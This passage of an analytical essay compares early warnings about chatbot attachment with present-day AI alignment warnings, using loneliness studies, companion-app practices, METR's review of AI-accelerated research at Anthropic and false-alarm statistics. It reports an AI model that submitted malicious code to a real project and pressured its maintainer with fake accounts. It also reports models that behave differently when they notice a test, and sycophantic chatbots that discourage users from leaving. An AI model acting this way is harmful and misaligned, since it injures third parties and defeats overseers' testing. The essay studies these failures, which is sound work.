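Surveys of people who already use companion apps look worse for the apps. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. The 12% who gave companionship as their main reason reported lower well-being than the others (a coefficient of −0.48), especially if they used the app intensively and confided in it a lot. Heavy use in general went with higher well-being, so hours of use alone are a poor guide to how users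 are doing.

But participants answered the survey only once, and people with fewer friends were more likely to use the app for companionship. Loneliness could easily explain both the use and the low well-being. A headline from Stanford, where much of the team works, suggests a causal effect that the survey could not establish (*AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, 2026).

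To find out whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. Those who increased their use then tended to feel more isolated in the next survey, so isolation and chatbot use may reinforce each other.

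The evidence that chatbot use increases isolation is shaky, though. Folk and Dunn found this link when they measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, low connection still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted lower connection. They urge caution because the analysis was exploratory. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that their definition of social use was also broad enough to include asking for advice on life decisions. A combined analysis of 21 papers, cited in the scoping review on harms, also found links in both directions.

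*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year. People who used the app intensively at the start were more likely to use it for companionship and confide in it later, so a bond can grow out of what began as entertainment. Early use did not directly predict later well-being. But people who were still heavily engaged after a year spent less time with other people and had lower well-being.

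That fits Turkle's fear that simulated company replaces the real thing. But the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and final well-being in the same survey. A man who lost his job during the year, stopped going out and turned to Character.AI for company would produce the same pattern. Only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the second survey, and those who didn't may have been doing better or worse than those who did.

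On present evidence, loneliness leads people to chatbots more clearly than chatbots make people lonely. Both probably happen.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of trial, in which 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day had to give up AI assistants. About half had to do so for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked the sites, and the researchers checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

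People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others by 0.10 of a standard deviation. If loneliness follows a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the group to being less lonely than 54% of it. This small effect was still present two weeks after they could use AI again. They also saw more people in person, but their mood and general well-being did not change.

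These findings are open to doubt. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have just given something up may want to believe it did them good. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group, so the groups may no longer have been comparable, although the researchers adjusted for this. All the participants had also agreed in advance to stop using AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded anyone who felt unable to stop.

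The result is nevertheless the best evidence so far that an ordinary chatbot makes people lonelier, but it has very little to do with emotional attachment. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. When they went without it, some participants asked a relative for a recipe or talked an idea through with a colleague. The chatbot had replaced these small exchanges because it was convenient.

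Sparrow and the Sharkeys were right to worry about the loss of human contact. But critics of chatbots have mostly looked for the harm in simulated affection. If Zhao and colleagues are right, a company could remove every affectionate phrase from its chatbot and still leave its users slightly lonelier.

### Too rare for a trial to find

The trials are most informative about ordinary people who use a chatbot a little. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and about seven in ten had never used a companion app. Character.AI's users averaged 75 minutes a day. Results from a month of light use cannot tell us much about the effects of using a chatbot heavily for years.

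Severe dependence may also be too rare for a trial of this size to detect. If OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is roughly right, a random group of 981 users would include one or two people with heightened attachment, and a group of 2,028 would include about three. Even if the chatbot severely harmed all three, the average would hardly change. The deaths that led to lawsuits are therefore compatible with trials that find no average harm.

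Conversations with companion apps give some idea of what happens to heavier users. Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adults who used Replika or Character.AI, after removing those that consisted only of role-play. They found at least one sign of excessive reliance, such as repeatedly seeking comfort or deferring to the program's judgment, in 63% of the conversations, and visible harm in 12 of them (10.5%). Most people who rely on a companion don't seem to be harmed by it, at least not in ways that they type into the chat. But harm in about one in ten conversations is not negligible, even if the volunteers may not be typical.

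Repeating Zhao and colleagues' experiment with devoted users of companion apps would test the harm claim much more directly. It would have to last longer than two weeks, because the first result might just be grief. Luka's customers were miserable when their companions changed, which shows that they were attached but not that they had been better off before.

The claim that chatbots cause harm remains unproven for the average user, and any effect of light use over a few weeks is probably small. The claim is probably right for a minority who use companions heavily in place of other people. Turkle's larger prediction, that a generation raised with machines will expect less of one another, has not been fairly tested.

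### What a warm voice makes people believe

Experiments can show whether simulated affection leaves people with false beliefs, though not whether simulating it is wrong. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people were more inclined after a month with the warmer versions to think that AI seemed conscious, by 11 points out of 100, and that it was conscious, by 5 points. The belief that AI was conscious did not increase after a single conversation. Most participants still thought that AI was not conscious.

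Everybody had talked to the same underlying model, with one setting turned up or down. The change in style had altered people's beliefs about what AI is, though they had learned nothing about whether machines could ever be conscious.

Participants also made a plainer mistake about memory. Among those whose chatbot could not see their earlier conversations, people with a warm version rated it 13 points more tailored to them than people with a cold version did. They felt that the program knew them, which is the illusion Weizenbaum described in 1966.

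These results support Sparrow's view that simulated feeling misleads people, but not his claim that the comfort depends on being misled. Sahandi and Banks's survey suggests that many people can be close to a chatbot without thinking it has any feelings, and Rodogno's comparison with fiction fits these people well.

The remaining disagreement is a moral one about people who know that their companion feels nothing but like to hear it say that it missed them. More data will not settle it, but could show how many users are in that position and how many, particularly children, half believe what they hear.

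Companies have done little to meet the objection. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement includes a sample answer to a user who prefers talking to AI over talking to people. The answer sensibly encourages the user to value human company, but it also includes the line "I'm really glad you enjoy talking with me."

### What companies did with the bond

Scheutz's prediction that somebody would exploit these bonds looked speculative in 2012, but evidence about the products now mostly supports it. XiaoIce's team judged its companion by the number of turns in a conversation, Chai trained its chatbot to keep people replying, and five of six popular apps sometimes tried to stop users from leaving.

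General assistants have moved in the same direction, perhaps less deliberately. Kirk and colleagues measured how much the behavior of 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025 encouraged a relationship with the user. The average score rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. Another language model assigned the scores, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

The trial suggests how this could happen without anyone planning it. People found the warm chatbots more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100 in the first conversation, but by only 4 points in the twentieth. A company that collects ratings after single conversations will therefore overestimate how much people value warmth in the long run, and train its models accordingly. Participants liked a moderately warm chatbot better than a very warm one, which seems to set a natural limit on warmth. Attachment was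 also highest at moderate warmth, so a company that gave people what they liked would end up close to the level of warmth that made them most attached.

Some evidence counts against the warnings. Flourish did not try to stop users from leaving. OpenAI shelved its erotic chatbot and estimates that an October 2025 update cut replies that broke its rules on emotional reliance by about 80%. Character.AI's bankruptcy also makes it less certain that companies will get rich from users' emotional attachment.

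| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People bond with programs they know to be programs | OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of weekly users; more sadness at parting from warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial; grief after updates | Most users show no such bond; strict attachment is not established | Right, though "delusional" was the wrong word |
| The bonds leave people worse off | Lower well-being among people who use companions heavily for company; serious individual cases | No average harm from warm chatbots over four weeks; brief relief from loneliness; lonely people seek chatbots out | Unproven for most users, probably right for a minority |
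| Simulating feeling is deception, and wrong in itself | Warm chatbots changed beliefs about consciousness and seemed to know people they had no record of | Many users feel close to a chatbot without crediting it with a mind | Partly right on the facts; the moral question is one that data cannot settle |
| Makers will use the bond for their own ends | Companion apps tuned to prolong conversations and delay goodbyes | Flourish's restraint; OpenAI's later changes; Character.AI's bankruptcy | Right about many companion apps, less clear for general assistants |

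## What the history implies for warnings about AI alignment

Weizenbaum was right that people would bond with programs, and Scheutz was right about what many companion apps would do with the bond. Today's warnings about AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, concern a different danger. People who give these warnings fear that very capable systems will pursue something else, and that nobody will be able to stop them. The accuracy of the earlier warnings is therefore weak evidence that the alignment warnings deserve a better hearing than those two got. Alignment researchers were also slow to notice emotional attachment themselves.

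### How alignment researchers treated attachment

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda by Dario Amodei and others, described five practical problems with machines that learn, none of which concerned people becoming emotionally attached to them. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) repeats the earlier paper's example of a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up.

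The computer scientist Stuart Russell did warn that a system might nudge people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, and DeepMind researchers included confiding in chatbots in their 2021 list of risks. But Kirk and colleagues found that the effect of AI on what people want had received "surprisingly little empirical attention".

In 2023 a blogger on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, described falling in love with a chatbot's character after hours of conversation. "I never thought I could be so easily emotionally hijacked," the blogger wrote. That March the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter mentioned propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control, but not emotional attachment to chatbots.

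Some signatories of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments were worried about attachment. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, told them that humans "have not changed since those early interactions with ELIZA", though AI had become far more powerful. Camilo Rojas of the MIT Media Lab objected to products that presented ChatGPT as a coach, because people form strong bonds with coaches. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, mentioned a Belgian man who had died by suicide after talking to a chatbot.

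So by 2023 people close to the alignment debate had at least noticed the old warning. The interviews don't show much more than that. The students wrote the paper for a course, interviewed almost only people who had signed, and gave attachment three paragraphs among sections on jobs, fraud, war and the environment.

### Attachment as an alignment problem

Kirk and colleagues argue that alignment has to cover the relationship between a person and a system. In the usual method, developers work out what people want, and then people judge whether the system has provided it. Both steps assume that what people want stays the same while they use the system.

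Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her make friends. After three months of nightly conversation, she has made none and would rather talk to the chatbot. Its scores rise because it now gives her what she wants, and because she likes it and so rates its replies more generously. From those scores, the developer concludes that the product is well aligned.

Kirk and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for when a system uses social cues to raise a short-term score, such as ratings or conversation length, in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o fits this description well, since OpenAI had not intended the model to flatter users.

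Chai's chatbots are a less clear example of misalignment, because the company trained them to keep people talking. If alignment means doing what the designer intends, they were aligned, and better alignment methods would have made them even harder to leave. Much of the harm in this history comes from a conflict between the interests of companies and their customers, which better control of the model won't remove.

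Attachment also affects whether people can switch a system off, one of the alignment field's oldest concerns. Researchers have mostly imagined a capable system that resists, but Kirk and colleagues observe that users' heartbreak can protect a system from change even if the system does nothing. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, users campaigned to get it back. The campaign was about a product, and OpenAI could have ignored it, but it is one of the few real examples of people resisting the withdrawal of an AI model because they loved it.

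### Why the field looked elsewhere

One reason for the neglect is technical. Kirk and colleagues point out that researchers treated people's preferences as stable and independent of the system because this made their problems tractable. It is hard to design a program that satisfies someone's wishes if the program keeps changing those wishes.

Researchers' expectations about the source of danger probably mattered more. Struckman and Kupiec quote the Future of Life Institute's view that extreme risks come "not from AI's potential malevolence or consciousness, but from its competence". ELIZA, at 411 lines of code, had almost no competence, so researchers who expected danger to grow with competence had little reason to study a problem that such a program could cause.

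Alignment researchers can also say that they put larger risks first because there were few people in the field in 2016. If there is even a modest chance that AI could kill everyone, a year spent studying lonely people's attachment to chatbots may be a poor use of a researcher's time, especially when Turkle and others are already studying the subject.

That is a fair argument about how to divide the work, but it doesn't excuse ignoring what the others found. Companion apps were a public example of systems whose scores went up while some of their users did worse. Alignment researchers could have used them to practise detecting that kind of failure while the stakes were comparatively low. Critics of alignment research can also use this argument against it, since they often say that current harms should come before speculative ones, and chatbots were already causing some.

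### When the evidence is also a trade secret

The psychiatrists who saw people confide in ELIZA thought they had found a treatment, though the same behavior could be read as a warning. Findings about the speed of AI research can also be read as either good news or a warning.

METR, the nonprofit that also tested GPT-4o in 2024, examines how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and adds that METR thought AI was probably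 responsible for most of the acceleration.

This figure is alarming if you think that systems that help build their successors may become more capable faster than anyone learns to control them, but customers and investors take it to mean that better products will arrive sooner.

The evidence behind a warning about AI can also help developers speed up their research. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, because publishing a method for faster research would spread what METR was worried about. But the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the conclusion, whereas Weizenbaum had published the whole DOCTOR script.

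The present case is better in one respect. Colby had no document that defined confiding in a machine as a danger sign in advance. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, so the company had committed to treating a large enough speed-up as a risk before it knew whether one would occur.

### The warning and the worldview

AI researchers in 1976 could dismiss what Weizenbaum had seen along with his views on science and the Vietnam War. The pause letter had a similar weakness. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist who signed it, "disagreed with almost every line". Baeza-Yates thought the letter asked for the wrong thing and gave the wrong reasons. Almost none of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec reached had much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. They signed mainly to get the attention of developers,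 regulators and the public.

They got it, and more than 50,000 people signed within two months. But a critic who showed that a six-month pause was unworkable could feel he had answered every signatory, including those worried about fraud or lonely people. One signatory was Benjamin Kuipers, who had complained in 1976 that Weizenbaum's shrillness would distract readers from his important concerns.

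Mowshowitz's article on the METR assessment moves quickly from an estimate of about 2 to the view that very rapid progress would be "likely to cause everyone to die". He lists ways the forecast could fail, but a reader who finds that conclusion absurd may still discount the estimate too. METR reached the estimate from other evidence, and it could be right even if Mowshowitz is wrong about what would follow from it.

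Opponents can also bundle separate concerns together. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) advised policymakers to hold off on new laws aimed at generative AI until "the hysteria dissipates". Like "resistance", the word Selmi and colleagues used in 1982, "hysteria" describes worried people without addressing whether they are right. Some of the concerns may well have been exaggerated, but policymakers need to know which ones.

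Some of Weizenbaum's intellectual heirs reject the premise of alignment warnings. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025), of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, cites Weizenbaum as a forerunner and argues that AI systems have no intentions, cannot lie and do not act in any meaningful sense. He thinks talk of independent machines draws attention away from the companies that build and use them.

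Rehak is right that companies should answer for their products. But a system can be dangerous without having intentions, just as Replika didn't need feelings for its customers to grieve when it changed. A program that sends malicious code to a stranger's computer causes the same harm whether philosophers call this an action or an error. Rehak also classifies every existing system as a tool built for a single task area, which is out of date.

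### Reassurance needs evidence too

In the trials of Paro, researchers could measure a small benefit within weeks, while the loss Turkle feared might take a generation to appear. The imbalance is more extreme in AI research. A company can measure how much code its models write each day, but there is nothing to measure in a catastrophe that has not happened, and nobody can run a controlled trial of humanity losing control of AI.

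The lack of evidence should concern both sides. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence of the overall level of risk, in part because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. At OpenAI, some staff had thought a study of 981 people was too small to justify reminding users to take a break. People in companies may not notice that they demand stronger evidence for slowing down than for continuing.

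The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* describes a similar habit among some scientists of waiting for very strong proof before accepting that something causes harm. This high standard is useful in a journal, where a false claim can mislead researchers for years, but it is less suitable for deciding whether to take a precaution that requires little money or effort.

Legislators mostly waited for deaths before acting on emotional attachment to chatbots. Phillip Isola, an MIT professor who signed the pause letter, said that many people take the pragmatic view that regulation needs a first catastrophe. That approach is harsh, but it can work if the catastrophe is limited and the survivors can change the rules. Benjamin Rosman, another signatory, feared that with advanced AI there might be "only one shot at getting something right". If he is correct, waiting for victims and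 transcripts is a much worse plan for alignment than it was for companion apps, but nobody can confirm his forecast in advance.

### Permission to look

OpenAI's advisers could object to adult mode but not stop it. METR was in a similar position at Anthropic, though with better terms. It saw a private version of the company's August 2026 risk report and other internal data, and it could disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information. Anthropic kept the right to redact anything not already public.

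The arrangement led to a public disagreement. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a larger figure as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The estimate is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter, but "not yet" suggests that the speed-up was well below 2.

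METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after the review came out, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

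That looks like a warning that a company noticed, answered and perhaps acted on within a week. Outsiders cannot tell how much METR's review influenced the decision. The decision also remained Anthropic's, and a company with a worse record or a less patient board could have refused METR access.

Regulation of advanced AI is further along than it was for companion apps, which no agency clearly oversaw for years. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But neither law requires a company to get official approval before releasing a new model, whereas drug companies need approval before selling a new medicine.

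### What has changed since Weizenbaum

People who warn about alignment have several advantages over Weizenbaum, starting with their positions in the industry. Amodei, who co-wrote the 2016 agenda, now runs Anthropic. In September 2026 he urged AI companies to slow down, because AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors. Critics can't credibly tell him that he doesn't understand where the field is going, which is more or less what McCarthy and others told Weizenbaum.

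His position also gives people a reason to doubt him. When the head of a company says that its technology is powerful enough to be dangerous, he is also telling investors that it is powerful. A slowdown that applies to every company also tends to benefit whichever one is ahead. Neither point shows that he is wrong. A warning from an executive is more convincing when his company gives something up to act on it. Unlike a professor, he can make that happen by delaying his own product.

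The other advantage is that researchers can reproduce some of the failures. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a test that July in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. The institute reports that no harm resulted.

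The researchers then replayed the scenario with variations. Telling the model that the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not make it attack less often, although its answers to separate questions often described such an attack as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output referred more often to being in a test, so they might behave worse when nothing suggests they are being tested.

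Weizenbaum's evidence was one woman's request for privacy, and unlike the institute, he could not repeat his observation under slightly different conditions. A sceptic about alignment can dispute what the institute's test implies for ordinary use, but not whether the behaviour occurs.

In another way, Weizenbaum's case was easier to make, because people were already bonding with the programs he warned about and a critic could have checked this in an afternoon. The most serious alignment warnings concern systems that do not exist yet. Researchers can show by experiment that a current model sometimes ignores its users' interests, but whether this leads to a permanent loss of human control depends on how much more capable later models become and whether safeguards improve as quickly.

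### Radio addicts and leaded petrol

All of these comparisons start from a warning chosen because it came true, though only in part. One could just as easily compare alignment with other warnings about technology that faded away.

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, a paediatrician who studied several hundred American children in 1941. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema, and compared them to alcoholics. The number of radios Americans owned had risen from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million by 1940. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for children's maladjustment, and his work helped bring about laws restricting the comics. Similar alarms followed over television, video games and social media.

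Orben describes a cycle with four stages:

1. People become frightened of a new technology, usually because of what it might do to children.
2. Politicians take up the fear and ask scientists for answers.
3. Scientists have no general theory to build on, and so they start again with basic questions.
4. Before they have useful answers, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves to that.

Warnings about chatbots and children fit this pattern uncomfortably well, even in their talk of addiction. In 2010 a busy official could reasonably have seen the Sharkeys' paper on robot nannies as the same kind of warning as Preston's paper on the radio. Warnings about alignment fit less well because they concern everyone, not just children. Many also come from people who build the technology, whereas critics of comic books seldom drew them.

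But in the cases Orben describes, evidence did not settle whether the old fears were justified, and people moved on anyway. A worry that disappears because a newer gadget has arrived might have been wrong from the start, or people might have adapted to a real loss and stopped noticing it. "They said that about the radio" is therefore a weaker reply than it seems, since few people know whether the critics of radio were wrong.

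The opposite collection is just as selective. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes on hazards such as asbestos, mercury and leaded petrol. At a one-day hearing on leaded petrol in 1925, many American experts warned of the likely damage to health. Industry chose lead even though an equally effective additive made from alcohol was available. For decades, companies and the researchers they paid supplied most of the information about lead. Countries began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s.

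These cases share several features with the history of chatbots. Opposition from businesses and established scientists delayed action, as did institutions that favoured the short term. In a chapter on a solvent that leaked from the linings of water pipes, David Ozonoff writes that the science was not hidden but was "ineffective in guiding and catalysing action". The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* quotes the preface to the first volume, which blames a lack of political will more than a lack of trusted information.

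Yet every case study in the first volume covers a hazard that people warned about early and nobody acted to prevent. A reader will naturally feel that early warnings are usually right. PreventionWeb, a site about disaster risk, notes that five of the stories in the second volume show the benefits of a quick response, but the danger was real in those cases too.

### Four false alarms in 88

The agency tried to correct this with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in which Hansen and Tickner searched for cases where a government had acted against a danger that turned out not to exist. They collected 88 examples that critics of regulation had put forward. In about a third the danger was real, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain. Only four met their definition of a false positive: swine flu in 1976, saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner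 conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

The Scientific Alliance, in a critique published by Cambridge Network, objected that the definition made this result likely. An alarm counted only if a government had regulated and scientists were highly confident that there was no danger. This excludes false warnings that did harm without leading to regulation. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism led parents to refuse the vaccine, but it does not qualify because health authorities never restricted the vaccine.

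The objection is a good one, and the sample has another problem. Somebody had already called each of the 88 cases over-regulation, so four in 88 is not the proportion of all warnings that prove false. To find that proportion, researchers would need a list of every serious warning made in a given period, including the forgotten ones, and nobody seems to have such a list.

### A hundred warnings

An example with invented numbers shows why the missing list matters. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings about new technologies, 10 of them right and 90 wrong. The authorities can't tell them apart and ignore 80% of each kind. Each warning comes with a prediction that others can check early on. The prediction comes true for 70% of the right warnings and, by luck, for 10% of the wrong ones.

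| Group | Right | Wrong | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warnings | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Ignored warnings | 8 | 72 | 10% |
| Warnings whose early prediction came true | 7 | 9 | 44% |

A historian who studies only the 10 disasters will find that the authorities ignored eight of the people who foresaw them, but an ignored warning in this example is no more likely to be right than any other. The fact that Weizenbaum was ignored is therefore no evidence either way about whether someone else who feels ignored is correct. A successful early prediction, however, raises the chance that a warning is right from 10% to 44%.

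Whether to act also depends on the size of the harm and the burden of preventing it. Suppose the harm would be 20 units if the warning is right, and a precaution that prevents it entirely would impose a burden of 5 units. The precaution is not worth taking for a warning chosen at random, because the expected harm is 10% of 20, or 2 units. It is worth taking for a warning whose early prediction came true, because the expected harm is then 8.75 units. A precaution with a burden of 1 unit would be worth taking in both cases.

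Some people who warn about alignment would say that this puts the harm far too low. If the harm is 1,000 units, the expected harm even from an untested warning is 100, and almost any precaution looks worthwhile. This arithmetic is correct and is a serious reason to spend more on preventing very large disasters than on small ones. But the people who gave the 90 false warnings can also claim that the harm would be enormous. If governments accept the claimed size of a disaster in place of evidence, they will put most of their effort into preventing whichever disaster is described as the worst.

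### When a warning deserves action

A warning deserves more attention when its author states what should happen soon if it is right and what would count against it. Weizenbaum's claim that people bond with programs they understand would have passed a test like this in the 1970s if anyone had set one. Scheutz's prediction about exploitation would have passed a few years after he made it, because XiaoIce's makers published the measure of conversation length they were trying to raise. Turkle's prediction about a whole generation still would not pass.

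It also matters whether people who doubt the warning can reproduce the evidence. The replays of the Claude Mythos 5 incident do well by this standard. METR's estimate does less well because of the redactions, although METR's independence makes its judgment worth much more than the company's own. A government could have its own experts read the full evidence, which would help without making any secrets public.

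Cheap and reversible precautions need less proof than expensive or permanent ones. In 1976, twelve soldiers at an American army base fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. A member of an official committee suggested producing a vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Officials who considered the idea thought distribution would then take too long. The government set out to vaccinate the whole country and reached 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths. Storing the vaccine might have been a fatal mistake if an epidemic had come quickly, so a reversible precaution is not always safer. But since no epidemic came, storing it would have done much less harm.

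For companion apps, the easy precautions included a polite goodbye, a dismissible reminder to take a break and a question about whether the user had seen any friends that week. The evidence in 2012 already justified all three, but it did not justify a ban, and it still doesn't for most adults.

The warnings about alignment also need to be judged one by one. It is established that models sometimes do harmful things their makers did not intend, and this justifies strict limits on what they can access during tests. There is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, though the amount is uncertain. This is reason enough to require outside review and to agree in advance on what a company must do when it crosses a threshold. Informed people differ widely on the forecast that the process will end in a permanent loss of control. The forecast may justify burdensome measures, including a slowdown,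 but its supporters have to argue for it with evidence about AI, not the story of Weizenbaum's secretary.
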